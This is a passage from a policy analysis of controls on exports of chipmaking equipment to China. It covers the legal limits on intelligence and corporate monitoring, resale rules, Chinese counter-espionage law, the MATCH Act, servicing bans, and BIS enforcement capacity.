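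The exceptions matter for Brunel's cyberattack, which he describes as a joint task for the military and the intelligence agencies. Traditional military activities are not covert action, and in 2018 Congress decided that they include many secret military operations in cyberspace. The Pentagon might therefore be able to corrupt the stolen files without a finding. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memo intended to help law enforcement agencies use cyber tools against criminal organisations abroad, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump signed memo to allow use of cyber tools* (2026). A smuggling network might count as a criminal organisation, but a laboratory backed by the Chinese state almost certainly does not.

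Traditional law enforcement and counterintelligence are also exempt. If the FBI repeated its Cold War operation and sent an altered part through a middleman to identify his customers, it could argue that it was investigating a spy ring. That argument would be much weaker if its aim were to break a machine in Shenzhen.

Inside the United States, the executive order makes it difficult to plant a source in a company. Anyone working for an intelligence agency must normally disclose that connection to officials of any organisation they join. The agency can make an exception only under procedures the attorney general has approved, and only if the secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. The rule covers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, as well as ASML's light-source factory in San Diego. It does not cover ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, but an American engineer there remains a "US person",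 so an agency would need to meet extra legal requirements to tap her phone.

Intelligence agencies can share what they learn with BIS and lend it equipment and experts. Using the information at trial is harder, because a defendant may demand to see a report that prosecutors rely on, and the government may then have to choose between exposing its source and dropping the charge. A tip is therefore more useful if it leads BIS to an invoice or a crate that agents can obtain by ordinary means.

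### An allied service inside ASML

The Dutch government could legally place a source inside ASML. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 allows the general intelligence service, the AIVD, to recruit agents, follow people and use tracking devices. To target someone as a threat, the AIVD must have serious grounds to suspect that the person endangers the democratic order, national security or other important interests of the state. It must also show that the method is necessary and proportionate.

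The responsible minister must approve the most intrusive methods, including hacking and telephone tapping, and an independent board must then confirm that the approval is lawful. A separate committee supervises the services' work. Since July 2024, a temporary law has replaced some of the board's advance checks with continuous supervision by that committee when the target is a country with an offensive cyber programme, such as China. AIVD officers cannot arrest anyone, so they pass evidence of a crime to the public prosecutor. Prosecutors can also order the police to track a suspect's goods.

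The 2017 act lets the AIVD work with allied services, but it does not give those services any powers. The CIA would need Dutch permission to run a source in Veldhoven. Without it, the source could face prosecution, particularly since May 2025, when the Netherlands extended its espionage laws beyond state secrets. It is now a crime to pass information to a foreign power, or to do something harmful on its behalf, knowing that this could endanger interests such as national security, critical infrastructure or the exclusivity of advanced technology. The maximum sentence is eight years, or 12 if someone dies.

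The offence has no general exception for allies. An engineer who gave the CIA drawings of ASML's optics could well be guilty. If the engineer only reported that a broker had bought an old wafer stage, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the report endangered Dutch technology, and the engineer could argue that it protected that technology. The engineer might still have committed the lesser crime of disclosing company secrets, which Dutch prosecutors can pursue only if the company complains.

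The change also fills a gap that German Aksenov's case exposed, since prosecutors had to rely on computer crime and sanctions law.

If the operation failed, an American officer with a diplomatic passport would probably just have to leave the country. The recruited engineer would have no immunity and would bear most of the legal risk.

Carl Zeiss poses a similar problem in Germany. Working for a foreign intelligence service against German interests can bring up to five years in prison, or ten in serious cases, even if the service belongs to an ally. In 2016 a Munich court sentenced a German intelligence employee who had sold documents to the CIA to eight years. A Zeiss employee who gave an American agency only commercial information might not meet the legal definition of an agent, but could still face up to five years under Germany's trade secrets law if he knew the secrets would be used abroad.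 Germany's domestic intelligence service already advises companies on how to guard against espionage, so it is the obvious partner for an American agency worried about the diversion of Zeiss mirrors.

### Following, dismissing and screening staff

ASML is partly right that European privacy law limits its ability to track former employees. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose and legal basis for collecting personal data, and to collect no more than it needs. ASML could not legally keep secret records of where thousands of retired engineers live and travel. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or more than €1.2 billion for ASML.

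But the regulation does not stop ASML from investigating a reasonable suspicion. If a supplier reported that a former optics engineer was trying to buy EUV parts for a Chinese company, ASML could check his public career profile, ask him about the attempted purchase and remind him of his confidentiality agreement. If ASML paid retired engineers to stay available as advisers, their contracts could require them to disclose new jobs. The false names used in Shenzhen are a greater obstacle to such checks than the GDPR.

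Brunel's category of "pro-Chinese" employees would cause particular trouble, since the GDPR gives extra protection to data about political opinions and ethnic origin. Dutch equal-treatment law also prohibits employers from dismissing people because of their political opinions, race or nationality. ASML can dismiss an engineer immediately for copying secret files, but not for admiring the Chinese government. A Dutch company also needs its works council's consent to introduce a system for monitoring current staff.

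The GDPR does not apply to national intelligence services, so the AIVD could watch a former employee whom ASML is not allowed to watch. The AIVD would still need serious grounds for suspicion, and the 2017 act forbids it from processing personal data because of someone's race or religion.

Preventing engineers from leaving would be even harder. The fourth protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees everyone the freedom to leave any country. Governments may restrict that freedom for national security, but a general travel ban on people who know secrets is unlikely to survive a legal challenge. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a former rocket engineer. The judges noted that he could have passed on secrets without travelling.

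Dutch ministers can have a passport refused or cancelled if they have good reason to believe that the holder will endanger the country's security while abroad. That might stop a particular Dutch citizen from taking technical drawings abroad, but not a Chinese citizen travelling on a Chinese passport. There are also no routine passport checks on the way to an airport in Germany or Belgium.

Export law restricts sending files more tightly than sharing knowledge from memory. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, emailing a controlled drawing to Shenzhen is an export and needs a licence. The regulation also covers technical assistance, but mainly when the help is for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. An engineer who explains from memory to a seemingly civilian laboratory how to align a mirror may therefore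 break a confidentiality agreement without breaking export law.

In April 2025, the Dutch government published for consultation a bill to screen researchers and master's students at universities and research institutes before they gain access to sensitive technology. The bill is not aimed at companies like ASML, but ministers can already designate sensitive jobs in private companies, and the AIVD screens applicants for those jobs. Either check might detect someone who already has ties to a foreign service, but would not have revealed in 1995 that a newly hired engineer would accept a bonus from Huawei after retiring.

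### When the rules follow a used machine

American export controls still apply to a machine after its first sale, however many times it is resold. BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If a Chinese company resells an American etching machine to a listed fab in the same city, the seller needs a licence from BIS.

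European law mainly controls goods leaving the European Union. The Dutch foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues that its controls combine the Dual-Use Regulation with additional national measures. The national measures applied to exports from the Netherlands, so they may not have covered an immersion machine that a German broker bought and shipped from Hamburg. The EU listing of November 2025 closed that gap for the listed models. But once a machine has left the EU lawfully, a later sale between two foreign companies usually needs no Dutch or EU licence. The Dutch authorities can attach conditions to the original licence, such as a promise not to resell without permission, but they have more power over ASML than over a Chinese buyer who breaks the promise.

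American export controls can apply to the resale of a Dutch machine even when Dutch controls do not. South Korea is not among the 33 countries that BIS exempted from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment, so a used ASML machine may need an American licence to go from South Korea to China.

| Sale | American rules | Dutch and EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| New immersion machine, Netherlands to China | Usually exempt, unless the buyer or use is restricted | Licence for listed models |
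| Used immersion machine, South Korea to China | May require a licence | Usually none, apart from conditions on the first sale |
| Used American machine, South Korea to China | Licence if the machine, buyer or use is restricted | None |
| Used American machine, resale within China | Licence if the buyer or use is restricted | None |

The American rules also apply to the Chinese branches of foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* mentions a European company whose subsidiary in China supplied US-controlled goods to a foundry on the Entity List.

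A Chinese seller with no business abroad has less to fear. BIS can fine it, cut it off from American goods and add it to the Entity List, but no Chinese court will enforce the fine. A shell company set up for a single transaction loses little by being cut off afterwards.

### What local staff risk in China

Chinese law makes it dangerous for people in China to help with foreign export enforcement, even if they only report where a machine is. The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers documents and data relating to national security and interests as well as formal state secrets. According to CNA's *Intersections* (2024), a digest by an American research organisation, the revised law on state secrets covers science, technology and economic development and leaves the definitions vague. In 2023 the authorities arrested a Japanese pharmaceutical executive on suspicion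 of spying, and a Beijing court later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to give foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval. Companies can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the responsible employees can also be fined. If ASML's Chinese subsidiary sent BIS a list of machine locations from a server in Shanghai, it could violate this ban. Chinese regulators can also require a security review before a company sends "important data" abroad, even to its own headquarters.

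The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, prohibits anyone from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations, and it lets injured companies sue for damages. A toolmaker that disabled a Chinese fab's machine on American orders might therefore be sued in a Chinese court, but it would face penalties in the United States if it refused. China can also put foreign companies on its own list of "unreliable entities" and forbid Chinese organisations to deal with them. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, the company that had found TSMC's chips in a Huawei product.

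Toolmakers' service engineers in China face the most legal risk. Reading a serial number during a repair is routine, but an engineer who notices an undeclared lithography machine in the fab next door and reports it to headquarters for BIS could appear to be spying. The engineer may not know where the report will end up. Toolmakers should therefore not ask local employees to look for diversion. A machine that sends its location under a contract the customer has signed puts those employees at less risk, though the company may still need Chinese permission to transfer the data.

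### NATO's role

Brunel wants Mark Rutte to coordinate NATO's response, but the power to license, seize or ban exports lies with NATO's member governments, which in the EU exercise it largely under common EU rules. NATO also depends on its members for most of its intelligence. Its staff can compile what national services choose to share, but Rutte cannot order services such as the AIVD or the CIA to recruit or reveal a source.

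NATO decides by consensus, so any of its 32 members could block a joint policy. Japan, which makes much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and South Korea, which sells many of the used machines, are not members. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through a separate committee, CoCom, which included Japan. They dissolved it in 1994.

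## How much these measures could change, and at what cost

Measures against diversion would not affect lawful sales, however well they worked. Chinese fabs got most of their foreign machines lawfully, so governments that want to slow China's chip industry also have to decide which sales to keep allowing.

### What Chinese fabs bought lawfully

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, which was 39 percent of those companies' worldwide revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. BIS penalised Applied Materials for completed and attempted sales totalling $126 million, an amount that Chinese customers spent with the five toolmakers in little more than a day in 2024.

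Sales of immersion machines grew even faster. According to the Select Committee, China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Multiplying those shares by the totals in ASML's annual reports gives a rough number of machines sold to China.

| Year | Immersion machines ASML sold | Chinese share | Sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
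| 2022 | 81 | 26% | about 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | about 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | about 90 |

@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years' experience, estimates in *Lithography War* that about 350 machines now operate in China. If that is right, more than 40 percent of them arrived in 2023 and 2024, after the United States introduced its sweeping controls. The American Enterprise Institute also counts 90 machines for 2024 and says that ASML shipped them legally. Trackers would only have confirmed that those machines reached the buyers named on the paperwork.

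The 90 machines could process at most about 2.2 million wafers a year, assuming 100 exposures per wafer. Each machine exposes at least 275 wafers an hour, so it could make about 2.4 million exposures a year if it never stopped. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them, which makes roughly 90 to 120 exposures per wafer. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of "several million" looks high, though simpler machines can take over some of the steps.

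Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million of the logic dies that go into its AI processors. If 80 such dies fit on a wafer and only a fifth of them work, the low end of the yields reported for SMIC's 5 nm process, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, or 10 million exposures. Eight or nine machines running at half their theoretical speed could make those exposures in a year. Even if governments had stopped nine in ten of the machines that China bought in 2024, the rest would have been about enough for Huawei's target. Shortages of memory and packaging may well limit Huawei before a shortage of lithography machines does. The institute estimates that China still has only 1 to 2 percent of the chipmaking capacity of the US-led industry, so it evidently lacks more than lithography machines.

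The effect of better enforcement on total purchases is roughly:

R = d × c × (1 − r)

If 5 percent of Chinese purchases involved diversion, investigators stopped half of it, and buyers replaced a third of what they lost, enforcement would prevent 1.7 percent of purchases, or about $630 million of the $38 billion. These three inputs are invented for illustration. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of purchases that involves diversion, and the Select Committee did not look for violations.

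Money is a poor measure for the rarest items, however, such as a worn EUV mirror that might save the Shenzhen team a year.

### Substitute buyers and sellers

Companies now under American restrictions accounted for 45 percent of the Chinese revenue of four of the five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. This figure overstates the failure of enforcement because it includes sales made before the buyers came under any restriction. It also includes sales to companies that appear only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or on a list that restricts investment, and neither list prohibits selling them machines.

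The Select Committee uses Lam Research to illustrate how a new buyer can replace a listed one. Lam earned a larger share of its revenue from restricted Chinese companies than Applied Materials or KLA did. The Committee found that between 2023 and 2024 Lam "may have shifted" some sales from companies already restricted to newer ones that served the same purpose. The US government restricted the newer companies only later, possibly in December 2024.

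A newly founded company that BIS has not yet listed could order an etching machine, install it at the address on the order and use it there. Location reporting would show nothing wrong, and an honest employee would have no violation to report. By the time BIS lists the company, it may have bought most of what it needs. Chipmaking machines commonly run for decades, so a year of unrestricted buying can equip a fab for a long time.

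Ownership rules are of limited help. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so a rule that traced ownership up to the state would cover most of the Chinese market. If the rule stopped at a lower level of ownership, the state could avoid it by setting up another company that it didn't cover.

Restricted Chinese companies can also switch suppliers. As Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers, non-American toolmakers earned substantially more from these companies, although this revenue fell slightly in early 2025. Some of the trade apparently moved from American suppliers to Dutch and Japanese ones, which did little for American security and annoyed the American companies.

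### Countrywide bans and component controls

A ban on sales to the whole of China removes the advantage of using a substitute buyer. The Select Committee would extend it to every machine that can process large, 300 mm wafers, and to other equipment that China cannot easily replace. A ban would also make location reports much easier to interpret. At present, an NXT:1980i in Shanghai may be legal, so investigators have to find out which fab it serves. Under a ban, a machine that left the factory after the cut-off date and was transmitting from anywhere in Shanghai would be suspicious.

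But Chinese demand would not disappear. A fab that can order an immersion machine from ASML has little reason to buy one from a smuggler. If a ban stopped those orders, some of the money that bought 90 machines in 2024 would go to brokers and front companies. Diversion would become the main way to get more foreign machines, so there would be more need for used-machine monitoring, informants and customs checks.

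Component controls are meant instead to stop Chinese toolmakers from building their own machines. The Select Committee wants to restrict parts that are important for making chipmaking equipment and to ask the industry regularly which parts those are. Such restrictions could hurt a Chinese company that still needs foreign optics or lasers. But component controls are also the hardest to enforce, because parts are so hard to trace.

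### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act combines both remedies with limits on servicing. The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered in April.

Under this text, American officials would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment, mainly equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They would consider machines and also parts, such as light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat. Exports of listed equipment to anywhere in China would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The text also treats every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted facility, so foreign suppliers could sell these companies almost nothing containing American technology.

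The Netherlands and Japan would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the Commerce Department could extend this once by up to 60 days. If they did not comply, the department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Stanciuc gives the deadline as 150 days, so it has evidently varied between versions.

A long deadline gives Chinese fabs time to stock up. At their 2024 pace, they would buy about 74 immersion machines in 300 days. They might buy fewer now, because China's share of ASML's sales fell to about 16 percent in the first half of 2026. The drafters anticipated stockpiling and let the department grant the extension only if it also reported what it had done to prevent it.

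The text exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. Machines in these fabs could still be diverted, and would stand out less than others because they could lawfully be in China. The act would expire after five years.

The bill's sponsors dropped some restrictions after allied governments and American companies objected, but kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. In early December Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was still too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A delay now looks less likely, because on 9 December the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The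 Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The same package includes the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for AI chips. If the package passes, Congress will have chosen to track chips while relying on a ban for the machines that make them. The whistleblower programme is not among the three export control bills that The Business Times lists. The hearing that won over many legislators was about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, a problem that a ban on lithography machines would not solve.

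### Whether to stop servicing the machines

A sales ban does not affect the roughly 350 immersion machines already in China, so the debate over those is mostly about maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs where American toolmakers are not allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The toolmakers keep full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. The American Enterprise Institute says DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and warns that China could keep its present machines running indefinitely if service continues. If service stops, some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect all the machines to be inoperable within a year.

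That prediction seems too confident. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, often through local subcontractors, and those engineers would stay if the companies left. Chinese fabs could offer them more money to do the same job. Governments worry about engineers taking bonuses in Shenzhen, yet they would have put many experienced ASML employees on the job market at once.

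Parts would be a bigger problem. An immersion machine's laser eventually wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. It is unclear whether either could still supply a laser once ASML could no longer work on the machine. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. The fabs would probably have to take lenses and wafer stages from some machines to repair others.

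American toolmakers withdrew their staff from advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, and those fabs went on making advanced chips. But the Americans mostly supply etching, deposition and inspection equipment. Losing service on lithography machines might do much more damage, because Chinese lithography machines are not near the standard that advanced chips require, while Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near it.

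@lithos_graphein, who values the 350 machines at over $25 billion, thinks ending service would be a disaster for the United States because China could then service the machines itself and study them part by part. An owner has a strong reason not to let a competitor's engineers open a machine while ASML maintains it, but would lose that reason once ASML left for good.

The author is even more worried about data. Each machine constantly generates records that the fab running it cannot see, and ASML uses the records from its whole fleet to improve its designs. A Chinese toolmaker that took over the maintenance might gain access to these records and see how a working machine behaves over thousands of wafers.

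ASML would also lose its own means of monitoring the machines, because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts remote diagnosis and software updates as servicing, along with repairs and training. A law that ended both ASML's remote connection and its engineers' visits would work against any requirement for location reporting, unless it exempted location data. Investigators would have to rely on informants and on parts that appeared for sale.

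Those who favour ending service can reasonably reply that Chinese engineers already take ASML machines apart, as the Shenzhen team does, and that Chinese fabs fit second-hand parts without ASML's approval. ASML's presence has prevented neither. A fab that could no longer replace its immersion machines would also want to keep them printing chips rather than give them to a toolmaker to dismantle. And continued service helps fabs make chips this year, whereas a Chinese copy of the machines would take years.

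Both sides could be right. If fabs stripped 35 of their 350 machines for parts in the first year or two, production would fall but not stop, because they would still have 315 to make chips with. The 35 would be available for study, so China would be harmed early and benefit later. The size of the benefit depends mainly on whether a Chinese company could read the machine data without ASML's software keys, and @lithos_graphein is more certain of that than an outsider can be.

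A middle course would be to service only fabs that let ASML report where their machines are and what kinds of chip they make. Owners would have a reason to comply because they could lose the service if they cheated. A government that ended service everywhere would give up this leverage. The House text leaves some room for conditional servicing because it requires a licence, although officials would be expected to refuse most applications from advanced fabs. ASML would also have to persuade Chinese customers to accept the conditions, and Chinese data law might not let them.

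### China's own immersion machines

How long any of these measures would remain useful depends partly on Chinese toolmakers. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the maker of China's new immersion machines as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Shanghai's state-owned companies set it up in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), and it has absorbed teams from two older lithography companies. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC and other leading chipmakers.

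The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's, according to Potkin's source. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of them is very different from making tools that align patterns accurately and run reliably over thousands of wafers. In 2015, China planned to have domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, so it is about a year late on the easier goal, if these machines count as meeting it.

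If Aishengna kept to its plan and then doubled its output every year, it would make 40 machines in 2028, 80 in 2029 and 160 in 2030. It would not pass the 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024 until 2030, and its machines would probably still be worse. This is optimistic for a company that has yet to prove its first model. @lithos_graphein rejects the 2030 date altogether, noting that Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's and still cannot get them into advanced fabs.

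A ban on immersion machines might therefore stay useful for four years or more, about as long as the five-year MATCH Act would last. A location-reporting mandate would be useful for less time. If BIS needed a year to write the rule and toolmakers another to design and test the device, the first machines to carry it would arrive around the end of 2028. By then, Chinese fabs might be buying a growing number of domestic machines that don't report their location. Efforts to keep China from getting optics, engineers and machine data would stay useful for longer, because Aishengna needs all of them to catch up.

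The restrictions could also shorten their own useful life. According to Stanciuc, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on its sales would only make Chinese competitors build their own machines faster. ASML's earnings in China give him an interest in making that argument. The Select Committee replies that Beijing is already doing all it can. China's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and Chinese toolmakers may be unable to make good use of more money.

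The Committee's reply deals with money, but a new toolmaker also needs customers. SMIC would rather make chips on a proven ASML machine than spend months finding faults in Aishengna's. If ASML could no longer sell to it, SMIC would have to find those faults, and Aishengna would learn from them. Dassen is probably right about this. It is much less clear that the learning would outweigh the immediate loss of 90 good machines a year, and for the next few years it almost certainly would not.

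### Reactions in China and among other customers

When Reuters reported in August 2025 that American agents were hiding trackers in shipments of AI chips, Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a commentary that accused Washington of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game and warned that customers would go elsewhere. The commentary was propaganda, but the commercial threat was real. In the weeks after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia asked suppliers to pause work on it. The security concerns may have been partly a pretext, because China also wanted its companies to buy Huawei's chips.

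Beijing could turn away the H20 because it had a tolerable domestic alternative. It has no good alternative yet to an ASML immersion machine, so a Chinese fab would probably accept, reluctantly, one that reported its location. An etching machine that did the same might lose the sale to a Chinese competitor. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market had already risen from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. This is another reason to begin any location mandate with lithography.

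If such a mandate led Chinese customers to move 5 percent of their 2024 purchases to domestic toolmakers, the five foreign companies would lose $1.9 billion a year. A ban would cost far more. IO+ reports that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The companies could survive such losses, and some told the Select Committee that they do not need China for long-term growth. But they would have less to spend on research, while their Chinese competitors would gain the revenue and customers.

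Customers elsewhere would react mainly to secrecy. They could negotiate over a location function declared in the contract, but if a fab found an undeclared one, nothing the toolmaker said would fully reassure it.

### Friction with the Netherlands

The Dutch government objects more to Washington making the decision than to restricting China. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything in their power to stop the MATCH Act, and Sjoerdsma arranged to visit Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should agree on export restrictions, according to IO+.

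ChinaTalk compares the dispute over the MATCH Act with one in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. The article considers the MATCH Act less provocative, because talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years and the bill threatens companies' profits rather than Europe's energy supply. It also considers the dispute much less serious than American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO.

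That is probably true of the alliance as a whole, but anti-diversion work depends on a small number of Dutch officials, who could comply fully with an American law while doing very little to help the United States. The American Enterprise Institute supports a ban but accepts that it would cause deep friction with the Dutch government and probably Chinese retaliation. The institute would extend American jurisdiction to Dutch machines only as a last resort.

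### What BIS could handle

BIS is a small agency for this work. Even after the 23 percent increase, its 2026 budget is about $235 million, roughly the price of one advanced EUV machine. In 2024 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, which include several of the main transit points for diverted chips.

Most of the proposed measures would produce leads for the same investigators. If they had to check 1,350 whistleblower tips and 288 suspicious sales of used machines a year, at two working days each, the work would require about 15 full-time staff, not counting crate inspections or fab visits. Automatic alerts from machines would add to the workload, although toolmakers could filter out most of the innocent ones.

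Besides more staff, the Select Committee wants BIS to have modern computer systems and more flexibility in hiring. More funding would help, but experienced people are scarce, and investigators who know chipmaking equipment could probably earn more at an equipment maker such as Applied Materials.

A countrywide ban would save BIS some effort because its staff would no longer have to judge which Chinese buyers were honest. The House text of the MATCH Act would offset part of that saving by requiring BIS and the State Department to review the whole equipment market every year, report to Congress on each ally's controls and process licence applications for servicing. This work would come just as more Chinese buyers turned to smugglers.
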